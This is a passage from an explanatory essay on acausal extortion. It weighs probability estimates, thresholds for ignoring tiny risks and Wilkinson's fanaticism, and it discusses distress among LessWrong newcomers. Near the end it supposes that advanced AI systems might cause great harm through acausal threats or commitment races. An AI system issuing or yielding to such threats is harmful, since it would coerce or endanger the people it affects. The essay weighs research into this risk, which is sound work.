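(1/1,000 × 1/32) + (999/1,000 × 1/10^10) ≈ 1/32,000.

The total is about 300,000 times the skeptic's first figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Examining the conditions one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each still has a probability of only about 1.05%.

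Adding another objection barely lowers the estimate if it depends on the same assumption as the others. A sixth condition at 1 in 100 would cut the skeptic's first figure a hundredfold, but if the mistake raised that condition to one half as well, the estimate would only fall to about 1 in 64,000. An objection that doesn't depend on that assumption lowers the estimate much more. If the probability of identifying the demand stayed at 1 in 100 whatever else the skeptic had got wrong, the probability that all five original conditions hold would be about 1 in 1.6 million.

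Skeptics have some protection against being wrong about which decision theory is correct, because CDT and FDT both generally recommend refusing. FDT may not if the threatener predicts poorly.

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make the general point about scientific risk assessments, including assessments of whether particle physics experiments could cause a disaster. Such an assessment gives the probability of disaster assuming its main argument is correct, so a very low figure may mean little if the argument has a much higher chance of being wrong. The three apply this to their own reasoning too. They write that even with a 90% chance that people should take the official figures at face value, the remaining doubt would make a large difference. In the example above, that doubt would leave a total probability of about 1 in 320,000, still far above 1 in 10^10.

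They recommend relying on arguments with testable predictions, because testing helps expose flaws. Nobody can test predictions about distant threateners, so there is no obvious way to reduce the chance of a mistake to one in a million. The figures of 1 in 1,000 and one half are only illustrations, but a skeptic who argues for a much lower total has to defend much greater confidence in the assumptions.

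### When the imagined harm is extreme

A person deciding whether to comply should leave out the condition that the target would give in, since that is what she is deciding. With the same figures, the probability that the other four conditions all hold is about 1 in 16,000, or 1 in 100 million if she ignores the possible mistake. If the harm is a million times as bad as complying, then at the higher probability the expected harm she avoids by complying is about 60 times as bad as complying, before she allows for opposite threats. At the lower probability, a large enough harm would give the same result. So a small probability isn't enough to settle the matter for someone who multiplies probabilities by stakes.

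The philosopher Bradley Monton rejects this way of deciding in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. One of his reasons is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The game's expected value is infinite because each possible length adds $1 to it. But a player who gave up everything to play would almost certainly end up poor. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the problem, suggested in 1714 that people should neglect cases with a very small probability.

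Writers have proposed very different thresholds for a negligible probability, several of which appear in the online essay *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The table applies each threshold to the coin game and to the two figures for a threat.

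| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below | Value of the coin game | Ignore a threat at 1 in 16,000? | Ignore a threat at 1 in 100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | About $13 | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | About $17 | No | Yes |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | About $50 | No | No |

Under Monton's threshold, one could dismiss Bostrom's mugger, whom Pascal gave a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, but not an acausal threat at either figure. Monton regards the threshold as subjective within reason, so a person could choose a higher one, but high thresholds give bad results in other cases. If the chance of a serious crash on any one journey is 1 in a million, a driver who applied Buffon's threshold to each trip would never wear a seat belt, although the risk over 20,000 trips is about 2%. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* also discusses seat belts,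 and it suggests grouping similar outcomes before ignoring any. A billion conceivable threateners with a chance of one in 10^15 each would then count as a single risk of one in a million, though only if they all wanted the same act.

Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities also faces objections. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise procedure for ignoring them either still lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate some decisions or produces cyclic preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a similar choice between reckless and timid theories, including for bad outcomes. A reckless person would accept any certain loss to remove a tiny chance of a sufficiently great harm. A timid person would at some point refuse to make a possible harm vastly smaller if that made it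 even slightly more likely. Neither attitude is attractive, and a target who gives in only because the imagined harm is so great is being reckless in this sense.

### Wilkinson's defense of long shots

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the reckless side for moral choices. He defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability, however tiny, some finite benefit is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than a certain modest benefit. In his main example, $2,000 could either prevent one death from malaria or fund research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He admits that choosing the research is counterintuitive, but argues that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

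One of Wilkinson's arguments starts from the claim that saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. A very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. After about 13.8 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent could reject one of the steps without much embarrassment.

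Wilkinson therefore relies more on a stranger result. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, including how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. If she is uncertain enough about how well life went there, a modest safe benefit hardly changes her chance of reaching any given total, while a long shot improves it, so she must prefer the long shot. But she also knows that she would no longer prefer it if archaeologists settled the question, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks this inconsistency is worse than accepting fanaticism.

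If he is right, no probability is low enough to dismiss once the harm can be arbitrarily large. Opposing risks would rarely cancel out either, because they would have to balance exactly. Barrett notes in *In Defence of Moderation* that people who accepted fanaticism would constantly pursue tiny differences in probability, and that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if these always cancelled out.

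However, a fanatic has no general reason to give in to threats. The harm may be less likely if the fanatic refuses, and complying uses resources that could go to other long shots. Suppose complying lowers the chance of a great harm by 1 in 16,000, but the same money has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an equally great harm elsewhere. A fanatic who cares equally about both harms should refuse, and increasing both harms equally doesn't change the comparison.

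Wilkinson's defense is also limited to moral choices. Monton argues that people live only once, so they can't expect their gambles to average out. Wilkinson grants that this looks like a good reason to reject long shots when only one's own life is at stake, but he finds it less persuasive for moral choices, because a great many people make them and some of their long shots will succeed. So a person who fears harm to herself can ignore a tiny probability without contradicting him. His argument is stronger if she fears harm to others.

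### Complying, worrying or ignoring

A person who complies with the threat certainly loses something, and nobody can tell whether complying would raise or lower the chance of harm. When the threatened harm is of ordinary size, the decision is easy, because at a probability of 1 in 16,000 the harm would have to be more than 16,000 times as bad as meeting the demand to justify complying. When the harm is extreme, the arithmetic alone gives no reliable answer. She then has to rely on a probability threshold below which she ignores risks, on the fact that she lives only once, or on a general policy of refusing. The last two favor ignoring the threat, and so does the first if her threshold is high enough.

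Worrying takes time, harms well-being, and gives a threatener nothing it wants. It could help the person only by leading her to a better decision, and more thought can't supply the missing evidence about distant agents. Arnold argued that people should not think about acausal threats if doing so is dangerous, and that if it isn't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. His argument leaves out the possibility that careful thought is both safe and useful, which may be true for specialists but is unlikely for someone going over the same fear again.

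A commenter under Arnold's post gave another reason to stop thinking about the threat, which doesn't depend on refuting every version of it. Many questions would be hugely important if anyone could make progress on them, but have no practical importance while nobody can. The time to stop is therefore when further effort would no longer find anything out, even for someone who doesn't feel she fully understands the subject. A fanatic could reply that the chance of progress is never exactly zero, but time spent on this question is taken from other large questions where progress is more likely.

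Some people fear that they have already learned too much. One commenter answered that understanding an unusual decision theory, even in great technical detail, is different from using it to make decisions.

### Reports of distress

The best-documented harm from the idea of acausal extortion is the fear it causes. Arnold wrote in 2023 that about once a month the LessWrong moderators saw a new user who was frightened of Roko's argument or something like it. Others would explain why there was no need to worry, and the user would then raise a special case the explanation hadn't covered. In Arnold's experience, no amount of explanation really satisfied these users, and he suspected that seeking more explanations kept the anxiety going.

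He advised them to find something else interesting to think about, and to look after their sleep, exercise and friendships. He thought talking to a friend in person would help more than writing to people online, and he recommended therapy. He guessed that depression or an anxiety disorder played a part in more than 30% of cases in which the fear lasted over a month, and suggested that people with persistent, intrusive thoughts see a psychiatrist. He called all this advice first guesses, because he had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried and did not know what worked.

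This is one observer's testimony, and the cases he saw are unlikely to be typical. People who feel reassured by an explanation have little reason to keep posting, so a moderator mostly hears from those who don't. The 2016 LessWrong survey also suggests that most such worry is brief. Arnold's account does have some support from a reader who had been thinking about the subject for about ten months. The reader recognized the loop Arnold described and had found Critch's essay on norms, which was meant to be comforting, a little more frightening.

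Arnold also said he knew about 100 people who took acausal trade seriously, were not worried about extortion and mostly got on with their daily lives. They are his acquaintances, not a random sample, but they show that people can take the theory seriously without distress.

### Whether research is worthwhile

The case for specialist research depends on whether advanced AI systems might reason about distant agents, whether they might do it badly, and whether research could make a difference. None of these possibilities has to be remote, so researchers can make the case without appealing to fanaticism. It also doesn't depend on people being in danger now.

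Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI systems will cause great harm through acausal threats or races to commit, and that a team of ten specialists has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to prevent it. The team would then lower the chance of the harm by 1 in 100,000. If the same ten people could lower the chance of an equal harm by 1 in 10,000 by working on more ordinary problems with AI, they should do that instead. But if thousands of people already worked on those problems and ten more would lower the chance by only 1 in a million, the specialist team would be ten times as valuable.

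A figure of 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's threshold, but applying the threshold to each team separately would be a mistake. A thousand such teams, each working on a different problem, could together lower the chance of some great harm by about one percentage point. Seat belts are worthwhile for a similar reason, because small risks add up over thousands of car journeys.

The weakest part of the case for this research is its chance of success, since even Dai, who worries that the problem will return with advanced AI, had made little progress on commitment races. Work that would also improve ordinary bargaining between AI systems is easier to justify, because it would be useful even if acausal threats never matter. Researchers could also test how existing AI systems respond to threats and predictions in simple games, which would replace some guesswork with evidence.

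None of this is a reason to recruit frightened newcomers. Arnold thought contributing was unlikely to be a useful short-term goal for anyone distressed about the subject. He compared the urge to work on it to the late-night urge to contact a former partner, which is usually worth acting on only after it has faded.
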